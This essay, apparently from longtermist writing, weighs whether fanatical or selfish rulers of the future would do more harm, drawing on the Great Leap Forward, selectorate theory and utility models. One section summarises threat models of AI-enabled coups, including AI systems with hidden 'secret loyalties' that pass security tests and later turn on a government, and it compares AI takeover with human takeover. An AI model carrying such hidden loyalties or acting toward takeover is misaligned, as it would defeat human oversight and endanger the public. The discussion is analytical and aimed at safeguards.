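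In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Isaiah Berlin blamed much of history's political slaughter on the belief that all true values must fit together in some final solution. Anyone who believes this can justify any number of deaths, because permanent happiness would outweigh them. Berlin argued that liberty can conflict with equality, and mercy with justice, so no arrangement can ever give us all of them in full. If he was right, people have been killed for a goal that cannot be reached.

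Berlin's point is also a problem for the 0-to-1 scale, because some futures might be neither better nor worse than one another. Some goals are still worth aiming at, since a world without torture is better than a world with it on practically any weighting of liberty and equality.

James Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), asked why well-meant schemes so often go wrong. He found four things in the worst disasters: a state that simplifies society so that officials can count and manage it, great confidence in scientific planning, a government willing to use force, and a population too weak to resist. Simplified plans leave out the practical knowledge of the people who live under them, such as a farmer's sense of when a particular field will flood. Usually those people keep things going by quietly breaking the rules, but if the government is strong enough to stop them, the plan has to work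 as written.

### The Great Leap Forward

China's Great Leap Forward is the clearest large test of these arguments, because its stated aim was abundance. Mao launched it in 1958 to industrialise the country rapidly and overtake Britain's steel output within fifteen years. Within months, officials had merged nearly all rural households into huge communes, where people ate free in communal canteens. Peasants melted down pots and tools in backyard furnaces, producing much useless iron, while crops rotted in the fields. They also followed official instructions to plant seedlings far too close together and plough far too deep.

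Local officials competed to report miraculous harvests. The government first announced a 1958 grain crop of 375 million tonnes, when the true figure was about 200 million. Collectors based the state's share on the invented numbers, so villages handed over grain they needed to survive. The harvest fell to about 170 million tonnes in 1959 and below 150 million in 1960, but China kept exporting grain in both years.

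In the summer of 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Leap in a private letter to Mao. Mao circulated the letter to the assembled leadership, denounced Peng and dismissed him. The party then began a campaign against "right opportunists", and officials who might have reported hunger began claiming success instead. The worst year of the famine came after Peng's warning. The leadership did not close the canteens, import grain and let peasants farm private plots again until 1961 and 1962.

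About 30 million people died in China's Great Leap Forward famine, though estimates range from roughly 15 million to 45 million or more. The journalist Yang Jisheng gives 36 million in *Tombstone* (2008), and the historian Frank Dikötter gives at least 45 million in *Mao's Great Famine* (2010).

Historians disagree about how far anyone intended the deaths. Few think Mao began the Leap to kill peasants, but Dikötter stresses that much of the killing was deliberate. He estimates that at least 2.5 million of the victims died by beating, torture or summary execution, and he describes officials who withheld food from people they considered lazy or disloyal. He also quotes Mao telling a meeting in March 1959 that it would be better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. Anthony Garnaut, in *Hard Facts and Half-Truths* (2013), replied that Mao was speaking figuratively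 about cancelling industrial projects so that the rest would get enough materials.

Whatever Mao meant by that sentence, the early and late periods look different. In 1958 the leaders could believe their own figures. By the time they had dismissed Peng, they had received several warnings and had punished him for the most prominent one. Their conduct after that was worse than an accident, though it does not amount to wanting people to starve.

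The case is hard to classify as either intended or unintended harm. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* leaves accidental famines out of its count of mass killings because they reveal little about what anyone ultimately wanted. That is reasonable for a famine caused by drought, but in this case certainty and a willingness to use any means helped turn a bad harvest policy into a catastrophe. They could have done so even if every leader involved had sincerely wished the peasants well.

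### Whether kindness makes zeal safe

Kind aims did not prevent this famine, but Scott's example of a gentler scheme helps show what might have. In the 1970s Julius Nyerere's government in Tanzania moved at least five million people into planned villages, which were supposed to bring them schools, clinics and clean water. Officials sometimes burned houses to make people go, and farming suffered badly, but nothing on the scale of China's famine followed. Scott credits this partly to the government's unwillingness to use the harshest methods and partly to its weakness, since peasants could run away, trade on the side and stall. Kind aims probably did help in Tanzania by limiting what the government would do to people who disobeyed, but its inability to make everyone obey helped too.

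Doubt would have helped China most in 1959. If Mao had thought he might be wrong, he could have learned from Peng's letter when it arrived that year. The peasants' consent would have helped even earlier, because people who are free to leave a canteen will leave when the food runs out. The famine eventually ended, about three years late, because the Leap was reversible. The leaders could dissolve the canteens because peasants could still farm the old way.

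A defender of moral ambition could object that the Leap failed because of mistakes about ploughing and statistics, which a ruler with superintelligent advisers would not make. This is a good objection, but it only covers errors about how to reach a goal. The ruler could still choose the wrong goal, and that error may be harder to notice. If a ruler filled a galaxy with the wrong kind of happiness, for example, there would be no famine to reveal the mistake.

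Requiring consent is a poor way to prevent errors of this second sort. Forethought points out that much past moral progress came from mistreated groups who protested, went on strike and argued for themselves. Chickens can't do that, and neither can people who will never exist or digital minds designed to enjoy their servitude and never complain. Requiring consent can also protect the wrong people. Britain pressed many countries into giving up the slave trade, and slaveholders did not agree to it. The consent of those who bear the harm seems to be what matters, and sometimes they can't give or refuse it.

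A well-meant scheme can prevent extinction and still be a mistake, which is a reason to put more weight on doubt and reversibility. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical case in which terrorists will soon be able to kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would cut the chance of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also entrench more authoritarian control and less diversity, permanently lowering the value of the future by 5%. If the future is otherwise worth 1, refusing the government gives an expected value of 0.99 and accepting it gives 0.95. Accepting would be better if later generations could reverse those changes once the danger had passed.

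Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends giving major new laws and institutions an expiry date. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, the project that built the first global communications satellite network, began in the 1960s under interim agreements, which helped bring other countries in. Negotiations for permanent agreements opened five years later. A fanatic would find an expiry date hard to accept, because he sees no reason to let people reconsider what he is sure is true.

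### The bet in numbers

Some invented values make the choice between the two rulers clearer. Let the selfish ruler produce a future worth *v*. Let the ideologue produce a future worth 1 if his doctrine is right and −*d* if it is wrong, and let *p* be the chance that it is right. His expected value is *p* − (1 − *p*)*d*, so he is the better bet only if

*p* > (*v* + *d*)/(1 + *d*).

| Selfish ruler's value, *v* | Loss if the ideologue is wrong, *d* | Chance of being right he must exceed |
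|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0 | 10 | about 91% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 65% |

In the first row, a mistaken ideologue merely wastes everything, as the egoist does, so any chance of his being right is a gain. The argument for moral ambition is strongest here. Once his mistakes can do positive harm, he needs to be right quite often, and a narrow target makes that unlikely. Suppose he has one chance in ten of being right. Against an egoist who produces nothing, he is worth the risk only if being wrong would do less than a ninth as much harm as being right would do good.

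The size of *d* depends on one's moral view. "No Easy Eutopia" gives an illustration in which the worst feasible future is as bad as the best is good on some views, and 10,000 times as bad on a view that limits how good the future can be but not how bad. On that last view, an ideologue who would bring about the worst future if mistaken would need to be right more than 99.99% of the time. Most mistaken ideologues would do less damage than that, but even a moderate *d* would require a high chance of being right.

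The formula also shows how the safeguards help. Being able to remove a mistaken ruler lowers *d* because the damage stops sooner. Reducing *d* from 10 to 1 lowers the bar from about 91% to 50%. Willingness to doubt raises *p* because a ruler who can learn has more than one chance to be right. Kindness may lower *d* somewhat, since a kind ruler is less likely to torture people on purpose, but it does little to raise *p*.

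Someone defending the selfish ruler will say that *v* = 0 is unfair to him, because he may leave the surplus he has no use for to other people, who could do something splendid with it. *v* would then depend less on his tastes than on theirs. Roughly, it is the share he doesn't use, multiplied by the chance that he lets others have it and by the value they create, minus any harm he does with what he keeps. The share he doesn't use may be close to 1. Whether he would let others have it is a separate question about bargaining and trust. For the value they would create, MacAskill's estimate of 5–10% is a rough guide. If they reached 10%, and the ruler had an even chance of letting them try, *v* would be about 0.05 before subtracting the harm. With *d* at 1, that raises the threshold for the ideologue only from 50% to 52.5%.

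On an easygoing moral view, the same generosity is worth much more. "No Easy Eutopia" gives common-sense utopia an illustrative value of 0.8 on views that limit how good the future can be. With *d* again at 1, an ideologue would need a 90% chance of being right to be a better choice than a selfish ruler who let everyone live that way. If the selfish ruler kept enough suffering servants, *v* could fall below zero, and an ideologue with a less than even chance of being right might be the safer choice.

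## The view that unchecked power matters more than motive

The numbers in that comparison are useful only if someone can tell whether a prospective ruler is fanatical or selfish. People who blame unchecked power doubt that anyone can. A ruler's motives are usually mixed, he has good reasons to hide them, and they may change after he takes office. It is much easier to see whether courts, voters, rivals or generals can stop him, and on this view that also better predicts how much harm he will do.

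The political scientist R. J. Rummel made the boldest form of the claim in *Death by Government* (1994). After years of collecting estimates, he calculated that governments had killed about 169 million unarmed people in the twentieth century up to 1987, and concluded that "power kills; absolute power kills absolutely". Rulers have killed out of doctrine, greed, race hatred and fear. Rummel thought such motives were common, but that rulers' freedom to act on them varied. A dictator can act on a whim, without the early opposition that an elected government with a hostile press would meet.

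Rummel's counts are rough because he relied on secondary sources of uneven quality. Tomislav Dulić argued in 2004 that Rummel's figures for Tito's Yugoslavia were far too high. Errors of that size probably don't change the broad pattern, but the slogan is still too strong, because absolute power evidently permits mass killing without guaranteeing it. Sultan Qaboos of Oman overthrew his father in 1970 and ruled for almost fifty years with hardly any formal limits, serving as his own prime minister and defence minister. He allowed no political parties and fought an inherited civil war, but he mostly spent the oil money on roads, schools, hospitals, palaces and a symphony orchestra.

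### How many people a ruler has to satisfy

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues, explains why checks might matter more than character. Its *selectorate theory* assumes that every leader wants to stay in office, whatever else he wants. The selectorate is everyone with some formal say in who rules, and the *winning coalition* is the part of it whose support the leader needs. He can keep that support with private rewards, which go only to the coalition, or with public goods, which benefit everyone.

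Suppose a ruler has 1,000 gold bars and can either divide them among the supporters he needs to stay in office or spend them all on a water system worth one bar to each inhabitant. If he needs ten supporters, he can give each of them a hundred bars, and they will prefer the gold. If he needs ten thousand, he can give each only a tenth of a bar, and they will prefer the water. With a thousand supporters, the two options are worth the same to each. Whether the ruler is selfless or corrupt, he will lose office if he chooses the option his supporters value less.

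The size of the coalition relative to the selectorate matters too. In a one-party state with millions of nominal voters, the ruler may need the support of only a few hundred people. Each of them knows that he is easy to replace and that a challenger would probably leave him out of the new coalition. He therefore stays loyal for a fairly small reward, and the ruler can spend whatever remains as he likes.

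Leopold II of Belgium is an unusually good test of the theory because he ruled two countries at once. In Belgium he was a constitutional king who needed ministers with a parliamentary majority, and during his reign the country extended the vote and restricted child labour. In the Congo, which he controlled personally from 1885 to 1908, he needed little more than the agents who collected his rubber. They took hostages, cut off hands and killed people on a vast scale. *Leopold II and the Selectorate* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) attributes the difference to the countries' different institutions. Leopold may also have cared less about Africans than about Belgians, but Mobutu Sese Seko, who was Congolese, later ruled the same territory through a small circle and robbed it for three decades. Mobutu did not kill on Leopold's scale, though, so reliance on a small coalition doesn't fully explain the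 atrocities under Leopold.

The statistical evidence is contested. In "Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival," Clarke and Stone (2008) found that many of the results in *The Logic of Political Survival* changed once they controlled properly for democracy. Coalition size may therefore have little effect independent of other features of democracy. This would weaken the book's theory more than the wider view that unchecked power matters more than motive, since elections and courts also restrain rulers.

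### Stalin, Mao and Hitler

The three most notorious dictators of the last century are hard to sort by motive. There is good evidence that each sincerely believed his doctrine, and equally good evidence of his vanity, fear and cruelty.

Stalin joined the revolutionary underground when doing so was likely to bring him prison and Siberian exile rather than a career, and he was writing Marxist theory long before 1917. After the Soviet archives opened, historians such as Stephen Kotkin found that Bolshevik leaders talked in private much as they did in public. But Stalin also personally approved lists naming some 40,000 people, most of whom his police then shot, and in his last months he had interrogators beat doctors whom he suspected of murdering their patients. As a Leninist he expected to find hidden class enemies, but he was also suspicious enough to see them everywhere, so it is hard to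 tell whether ideology or personal suspicion led him to approve the lists.

In 1917 and 1918, before he became a Marxist, Mao wrote egoistic notes in the margins of an ethics textbook. *Mao: The Unknown Story* (2005), by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday, quotes him as writing that people like him had duties only to themselves. The biography is hostile, and a student's marginal notes are weak evidence of what he believed. By 1927 he was defending peasants who humiliated and killed landlords, and he argued that every rural area needed a brief period of terror. He had no state power to gain by saying so, and within weeks the Nationalists were slaughtering communists. Historians usually attribute the Cultural Revolution, which he began in 1966, both to his fear that China would abandon the revolution and to his wish to be rid of colleagues who had sidelined him after the famine.

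Hitler was an unknown soldier in September 1919 when he wrote in a letter that the final aim must be to remove the Jews altogether. He was still demanding their persecution in the testament he dictated the day before his suicide, when he had nothing left to gain by pretending. But he also told his generals in August 1939 that everything depended on him personally, and gave this as a reason to fight soon. In March 1945 he ordered the destruction of Germany's own factories, bridges and railways. Albert Speer, his armaments minister and an unreliable witness, especially about himself, recalled him saying that the German people had proved the weaker and need not survive. This could have been racial doctrine about struggle, or spite toward a people he thought had let him down.

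Historians needed decades and open archives to learn this much, and they still disagree. People who had to judge these men before they ruled knew far less. Lenin's supposed warning about Stalin, dictated in the winter of 1922–23, concerned Stalin's rudeness and the enormous power he had already gathered, not his Marxism. Kotkin doubts that Lenin wrote it, but whoever did was right to worry about Stalin's rudeness and power.

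Motives can also change to fit a position, as when the careerist minister comes to half believe his creed. Althaus and co-authors suggest that this happened to some Nazi party members who began with only moderate antisemitic feelings.

### Followers who insist on fanaticism

A ruler with no ideological beliefs can still have to behave like a fanatic. If his winning coalition consists of believers who will desert him unless he persecutes heretics, he will do so despite his private doubts.

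Abdulaziz ibn Saud, the founder of Saudi Arabia, was sincerely devout but more practical than the Ikhwan, the tribesmen who helped him conquer much of Arabia and who regarded many other Muslims as unbelievers. When he tried to stop them from raiding territory under British protection, some of them rebelled, and he had to defeat them in battle at Sabilla in 1929. His willingness to compromise was useful only because he had other soldiers. A king without them might have let the raids continue.

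Selectorate theory explains such cases well because it focuses on what the ruler's supporters will accept rather than on what he wants. But motive still matters, because the supporters' values determine who suffers. A cynical ruler persecutes people because his followers are fanatics, and if they had wanted money, he would have paid them instead.

### Taking power with AI

In August 1991, hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government and failed partly because commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, even in an established democracy.

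- A head of state or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. He would then no longer need to persuade anyone to join a coup.
- The head of an AI company could build systems with *secret loyalties*, which appear to serve their users but actually serve him. Military robots running such a system might pass every security test and turn on the government after the army had deployed them.
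- A few senior people could have exclusive access to the best AI for a time. They could use its superhuman skill at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking to gain power until nobody could resist them.

Plotters might stage a military coup, build up forces of their own, or gradually dismantle a democracy's checks on power while keeping its outward forms. Egoists and zealots alike could take any of these routes.

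The proposed safeguards don't depend on the plotter's motive either. AI developers should write and enforce rules against helping with coups, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several independent parties. Governments should require the AI they use to obey the law rather than an individual official. They should also oversee the leading developers closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, so that a general who corrupted one supplier's machines wouldn't control the others.

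The best practical argument for this view is that a military AI that refuses to help overthrow a constitution can refuse everyone, without testing anyone's character. A reader of the essay by Althaus and co-authors made a similar point when he asked who would decide which ideologies count as fanatical. He preferred to make decision-makers accountable to the people their decisions affect.

If the safeguards fail, selectorate theory has little left to explain, because a ruler with a fully loyal machine army has a winning coalition of one. The cynic no longer has to pretend to be a fanatic, and the fanatic no longer has to compromise with careerists, so each can do whatever he ultimately wants. This is premise 3 of the case against the fanatic. The theory is useful for working out how to keep a person from reaching this position, but of little use for predicting what he would do there.

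### The kind of person who would do it

Motive might still matter less than it seems if nearly everyone capable of seizing the world had a similar character. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a rough research note, Davidson (2025) expects someone in that position to be a "pretty self-obsessed dark-triad kind of person", meaning one high in narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. People vary greatly in how moral they are, and those willing to take over are more likely than others to have these traits.

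This selection could easily make people with strong dark traits common among usurpers, even if they are rare among people with the opportunity to seize power. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two in every hundred people with the opportunity have such traits, and that they are fifty times as likely as the rest to take it. They would then make up about half of those who tried (2 × 50 = 100, against 98).

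Davidson notes that people with dark traits often behave badly because they gain from it. A man who already leads the world, and has amazing technology and abundance, has less reason to mistreat anyone, so he might act more morally once his power was secure. This supports the claim that a selfish ruler would be fairly harmless after he had won. But victory would also give him new opportunities for revenge and sadism, which Davidson treats as a reason to fear a human usurper more than an AI. On balance, he leans towards thinking that a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover.

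His suggestion about secure rulers conflicts with the idea that power corrupts. In an experiment reported in David Kipnis's *Does power corrupt?* (1972), students acted as managers. Those with more power over their workers tried harder to influence them and had a lower opinion of the workers' performance. Playing a manager for an hour is very different from ruling the world, but the result is some evidence that a ruler's attitudes could get worse after he no longer needed to hurt people.

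In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one reader argued that almost no competent person wants humanity to die out. Another replied that no one has ever had enough power to test this. Most conquerors had practical reasons to get along with other people, and even Hitler needed his inner circle. The commenter thought it plausible that Hitler would have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with something he liked better.

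The hopeful reader answered that once their physical needs are met, people mostly want things that only living people can give them, such as love, respect or fear. His opponent largely agreed but found this less reassuring, because a ruler with absolute power can make people cower and may come to find AI companions more satisfying than humans.

Other commenters argued over whether human limits would restrain such a ruler. One pointed out that even someone like Stalin has to sleep, needs affection and has a single body that others can harm. Someone replied that a ruler with powerful AI might escape most of these limits. Another commenter expected the harm to stay near the ruler, since power-seekers rarely have strong preferences about other galaxies. Someone objected that most people have views about how others should live, and that even a pure power-seeker would want distant matter to keep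 himself alive for as long as physics allows.

In most of these exchanges, one side predicts that a familiar restraint will survive and the other predicts that AI will remove it. In scenarios where the restraint disappears, the commenters return to arguing about what the ruler would want. Another commenter connected restraints to motives by noting that anyone who stole a powerful AI from its developer would have to be both able and willing to break into a large company or a government. Good security should make the pool of people who might end up in control a lot better, so a safeguard that isn't aimed at motive could still improve the motives of whoever wins.

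### Whether the doctrine came first

Althaus and co-authors argue that this view reverses cause and effect, because fanatics build totalitarian states more often than totalitarian states produce fanatics. Lenin called for a "desperate, bloody war of extermination" in 1906, and in 1913 he declared Marxism omnipotent because it was true. Hitler published *Mein Kampf* almost a decade before he took office. Someone who thinks that much of humanity is irredeemably evil can hardly want those people to have votes, lawyers and newspapers, so his beliefs commit him to destroying the checks that would restrain him. Althaus and co-authors also argue that Kim Il Sung's ideology helped create the institutions that, according to one objection, explain why North Korea is so much worse than South Korea.

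They seem to be right about the order of events. Lenin, Hitler, Stalin and Mao all committed themselves to a doctrine of violent struggle years before they ruled anything. But these are all fanatics who won, and we can't judge how dangerous fanaticism is without also counting the ones who lost. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo believed in a coming apocalypse, had plenty of money and recruited trained chemists. Its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people, and then the police arrested its leaders. It would presumably have killed far more if it had controlled the police. Hitler had much the same beliefs in 1925 as in 1941, but by 1941 he also had an army and no courts to fear.

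In *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, Barbara Harff (2003) compared the two factors across 126 civil wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997, 35 of which led to genocide or political mass murder. The risk was about three and a half times as high under autocracies as under democracies, and about two and a half times as high where the ruling elite held an ideology that excluded some group of people. Each factor mattered in a model that included the other, so neither is merely a sign of the other. But her cases all began with a state already in crisis, and the ratios come from only 35 atrocities, so it would be unwise to conclude that autocracy is the stronger cause.

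A simple way to combine the two views is to treat harm as the product of how much a ruler wants to do and how much others let him do. Checks deserve most of the attention while they still exist, because they restrain every sort of ruler and work without anyone having to know his motives. But they can't explain why one ruler whom no one can stop would be worse than another, since neither faces any checks. On that narrower question, Althaus and co-authors make the stronger case.

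### Violence in the name of liberal and technocratic creeds

The third view also warns against trusting a ruler because his creed sounds reasonable. The Indonesian sociologist who raised the massacres of 1965–66 with Althaus and co-authors drew on Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, Frankfurt School philosophers who wrote in response to fascism and war. They argued that reason can become mere calculation and control, so that a society gets very good at administering things and stops asking whether it should. On this account, people can do terrible harm through a confident, orderly worldview that they take for common sense, even if none of them looks like a zealot.

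One co-author answered that the Nazis were hardly heirs of the Enlightenment. They burned books, celebrated instinct and blood, and put the leader's intuition above evidence. They ran their trains efficiently, but people already used technology efficiently for bad ends in antiquity. He agreed that a society can keep its technical skill while losing its moral judgment, and thought the remedy was more doubt and willingness to revise beliefs.

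The co-author also denied that liberals make the same excuse as Marxists when they call their own side's atrocities lapses. The CIA had to hide its Cold War operations from Congress and the public because they broke the system's own rules, and the United States eventually declassified the documents. By contrast, Marxism-Leninism prescribes giving all power to one party, so the horrors that follow are a foreseeable result.

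This is a fair distinction, but declassification decades later did not help the Indonesians who died. They had no vote in American elections, just as the Congolese had none in Belgium. The same was true in British India, where famines killed perhaps 25 to 30 million people while officials used free-market ideas to justify doing little. Althaus and co-authors accept that laissez-faire ideology made those famines worse. Liberal checks mainly protect the people who can use them, so a liberal government can be nearly unchecked in how it treats everyone else.

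When the co-author defended liberalism, he relied mostly on separation of powers, the rule of law, universal rights and a free press. Apart from the rights, these are ways of restraining rulers and offer little guidance on what a ruler should want. In a note to the essay, he recommended such procedures over utilitarianism and effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), partly because they are more concrete and partly because effective altruism might itself become fanatical.

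## How quickly selfish wants run out, and who would gamble for everything

Once nobody can stop a ruler, what he does depends on what he still wants. In the case against the fanatic, the selfish ruler has *diminishing returns*, meaning that each additional galaxy benefits him less than the one before. That is probably true of real egoists too, but some people with diminishing returns would be content with a tiny share of the universe, while others would start a war for the rest.

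### Four shapes of want

Let *x* be the number of galaxies a ruler holds and *u*(*x*) their value to him. For simplicity, suppose there are 10 billion galaxies, which is about half the number within reach.

- With a linear want, *u* = *x*. The last galaxy is worth as much to him as the first.
- With a logarithmic want, *u* = log *x*. Every doubling adds the same amount, so he enjoys going from one galaxy to two as much as going from one billion to two billion. He cares less and less about each new galaxy, but his satisfaction has no ceiling.
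- With a saturating want, such as *u* = *x*/(*x* + 1), there is a ceiling. One galaxy gives him half of all the value he could ever get, and 99 galaxies give him 99% of it.
- With an all-or-nothing want, *u* = 1 if he holds all 10 billion and 0 if he holds even one fewer.

### Keeping 1% or fighting for the rest

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a ruler can keep 1% of the universe for certain, which is 100 million galaxies. He can also fight for all 10 billion, but if he loses he has nothing. If his chance of winning is *p*, he should fight when

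*p* × *u*(10 billion) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(0) > *u*(100 million).

Shulman applied this test to AI systems. The linear ruler fights if his chance of winning is above 1%, because everything is worth a hundred times as much to him as the share he already has. The saturating ruler fights only if his chance is above about 99.999999%. He already has nearly all the value he can get, so he would refuse a war with even a one in fifty million chance of losing. The all-or-nothing ruler fights at any chance above zero, because 1% of the universe is worth nothing to him.

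The logarithmic ruler never fights on these terms, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and so no prize makes up for the risk of total ruin. He looks even more peaceful than the saturating ruler, but only because defeat leaves him with nothing. If defeat leaves him one galaxy, his scores in powers of ten are 0 for losing, 8 for keeping his share and 10 for winning, and he fights whenever his chance of winning is better than 80%. The table gives the chance of winning that each ruler must exceed before he fights.

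| Want | Nothing left after defeat | One galaxy left | A million galaxies left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1% | about 1% | about 1% |
| Logarithmic | never fights | 80% | 50% |
| Saturating | about 99.999999% | about 99.999998% | about 99% |
| All-or-nothing | any chance | any chance | any chance |

The ruler with logarithmic utility values each added galaxy less than the one before, however many he owns. Yet even with a hundred million galaxies, he would start a war at odds that many real generals have thought they had. Diminishing returns alone therefore don't make a ruler content. Premise 1 of the case against the fanatic needs the stronger claim that selfish wants level off.

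The amount at which selfish wants level off also matters. The formula *x*/(*x* + 1) assumes that one galaxy gets the ruler halfway to complete satisfaction. If he needed a million galaxies instead, his threshold (with nothing left after defeat) would fall to about 99%. If he needed all 10 billion, it would fall to about 2%, and he would be nearly as dangerous as the linear ruler. A low halfway point seems right for physical comfort, but it may be wrong for a man who wants to rank above everyone else.

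The same curves determine the smallest share a ruler would accept to avoid a fight. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* suggests dividing a disputed good roughly according to each side's chance of winning a fight over it. That suits linear wants. With a 30% chance of winning everything, a linear ruler would accept no less than 3 billion galaxies, whereas the saturating ruler would settle for less than half of one. With a 99% chance, the saturating ruler would settle for 99 galaxies. The logarithmic ruler, if defeat would leave him one galaxy, would accept 1,000 at a 30% chance but would want about 8 billion at 99%. The all-or-nothing ruler would reject any offer short of everything.

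Real people also misjudge their chances. When ISIS began its campaign for a caliphate in 2014, it had perhaps $2 billion a year and tens of thousands of fighters, and its opponents had the support of the United States, which spent hundreds of billions on its military. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes the campaign to irrational overconfidence. That may be right, but someone with linear or all-or-nothing wants might have fought even if he had known the odds. It's difficult to tell the two explanations apart by looking at one war.

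People who take such gambles usually lose. A linear ruler who fights with a 2% chance of winning ruins himself 49 times out of 50. But a saturating ruler would never take that gamble, so anyone who did end up with everything would be more likely than most people to have wants that don't level off.

### A mostly selfish ruler with a small cause

Most real rulers want several things at once. Suppose a ruler's own comfort saturates as before and carries 99% of the weight in his decisions, while a cause with linear value carries 1%. He cares so little about the cause that he would accept only about a 1% risk of losing all his comfort to see it triumph completely. If he controls all 10 billion galaxies and spends *x* of them on himself, his total satisfaction is

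0.99 × *x*/(*x* + 1) + 0.01 × (the share of galaxies spent on the cause).

He should keep using galaxies for himself until the next one would be worth as much to him if it went to the cause. That happens when 0.99/(*x* + 1)² equals 0.01 divided by 10 billion, so *x* is about 995,000. He therefore uses about a million galaxies, or 0.01% of the total, for himself and gives the other 99.99% to the cause. If he gave the cause a weight of one in a million, it would still get 99% of the universe. It would get nothing only if its weight fell below about one in ten billion.

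A slight ideological leaning can therefore determine how an egoist uses nearly all of his surplus. A ruler who builds palaces might do most of his harm because he vaguely thinks that sinners ought to suffer, or most of his good because he vaguely wishes people well.

Forethought gives a similar argument as a reason for optimism. People with even a weak wish to promote the good should spend almost everything on it once they are rich enough. But Forethought also notes that the money will go to whichever wants diminish most slowly, and these need not be good or even moral. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as much as 1,000, or want as many blissful copies of himself as possible. *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* gives the example of a person who collects galaxies like stamps.

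The result also depends on the ruler's selfish wants saturating. If his comfort is instead logarithmic, scaled so that one galaxy scores 0 and all of them score 1, a cause with 1% of the weight gets nothing, because he would rather have even the last galaxy for himself. The cause gets a share only if its weight is above about 4%, and at 10% he still keeps 39% of the universe. So anyone who expects abundance to turn egoists into philanthropists or persecutors has to believe that their selfish wants saturate, not just that each extra galaxy matters less to them.

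The mixed ruler whose desire for comfort saturates would use the universe almost exactly as a fanatic would, but he wouldn't risk much to get it if defeat would leave him with nothing. In the earlier gamble, he fights only if his chance of winning is above about 99%, because he would lose his comfort if defeated. If defeat would instead leave him a million galaxies to live on, his comfort is safe either way and only the cause is at stake, so his threshold drops to about 1%, the same as a linear fanatic's. Letting a beaten ruler keep his luxuries is a common way to persuade him to leave, but it might also encourage a ruler of this type to fight in the first place.

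The timing of a bargain matters for a similar reason. Forethought observes that people with this mixture of wants might be easy to satisfy today, because they would get most of what they want from goods whose added value to them levels off quickly. Once they are very rich, only their linear wants remain, and those take a lot of resources to satisfy.

This arithmetic assumes that a ruler acts on every preference, however faint. Most people are too lazy to do that. With capable AI, a ruler would need to do little more than mention a mild opinion to have it acted on, but he might never bother to do even that.

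### Tinpots and totalitarians

Economists formally modelled the contrast between easily satisfied and insatiable rulers well before anyone applied it to galaxies. In *The Tinpot and the Totalitarian* (1990), Ronald Wintrobe described two extreme kinds of dictator. The "tinpot" wants to spend as little as possible on staying in office so that he can enjoy its rewards, such as palaces, Mercedes-Benzes and Swiss bank accounts. The "totalitarian" wants as much power over the population as he can get. Wintrobe took the contrast partly from the political scientist Jeane Kirkpatrick, who distinguished totalitarian governments from traditional autocracies in a controversial 1982 book.

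In Wintrobe's model, a dictator gets power from both repression and loyalty, and a good economy makes people more loyal. A tinpot dictator needs only enough power to stay in office, so when loyalty rises he can repress people less. A totalitarian dictator uses the extra loyalty to repress them more, since he can push them further before they turn against him. A recession lowers loyalty, so the tinpot cracks down while the totalitarian has to ease off.

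A toy model with invented numbers, much simpler than Wintrobe's own equations, illustrates this. In it, power equals repression multiplied by loyalty, and each unit of repression reduces loyalty by one unit. In a normal economy, loyalty would be 100 without repression. The tinpot needs 900 units of power, which he gets from 10 units of repression and 90 of loyalty. The totalitarian maximises power, with 50 units of each.

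| Economy | Loyalty without repression | Tinpot's repression | Totalitarian's repression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80 | about 13.5 | 40 |
| Normal | 100 | 10 | 50 |
| Strong | 120 | about 8 | 60 |

If the model is right that prosperity makes one type of regime milder and the other harsher, a researcher who lumps all dictatorships together could find that growth has no effect on freedom because the two effects cancel out. Islam and Winer (2004) made the same point in *Tinpots, Totalitarians (and Democrats)*, and estimated the effect of growth on civil liberties and political rights separately for different types of regime.

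Wintrobe also applied the model to particular rulers. According to *Purge to succeed*, a Times Higher Education review of his later book, he argued that the Shah of Iran was a tinpot who made the classic mistake of easing repression when the economy got worse. Wintrobe also counted military juntas as tinpots, which would help explain why so many of them hand power back. In the book, most dictators fall between the extremes. The Independent Review (1999) describes them as maximising a weighted average of power and personal consumption, much like the ruler who weighs comfort against a cause.

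Wintrobe's totalitarian doesn't fit the fanatic as well as his tinpot fits the selfish ruler. The totalitarian maximises power, and someone can want power over everyone without believing in any cause. The model therefore separates rulers who want enough power from rulers who want as much as possible, and some selfish rulers belong in the second group.

The model also assumes that dictators need people's loyalty, a need that an army of loyal machines would remove. The tinpot could then keep his palaces without repression, so he would have little reason to repress anyone, while the totalitarian would lose his only reason to hold back. If this extrapolation is right, advanced AI would widen the difference between the two more than any economic boom could.

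### Money, happiness and the very rich

No one has ever controlled resources on the scale of a galaxy, so the evidence about people's wants comes from those with ordinary amounts of money and a few with a great deal. A 2010 study suggested that day-to-day happiness stops rising at an income of about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth's *Experienced well-being rises with income* (2021) found no such limit in about 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed American adults, who said how they were feeling during their daily lives. Their happiness and their overall satisfaction with life both rose linearly with the logarithm of income, and just as steeply for high earners as for low ones.

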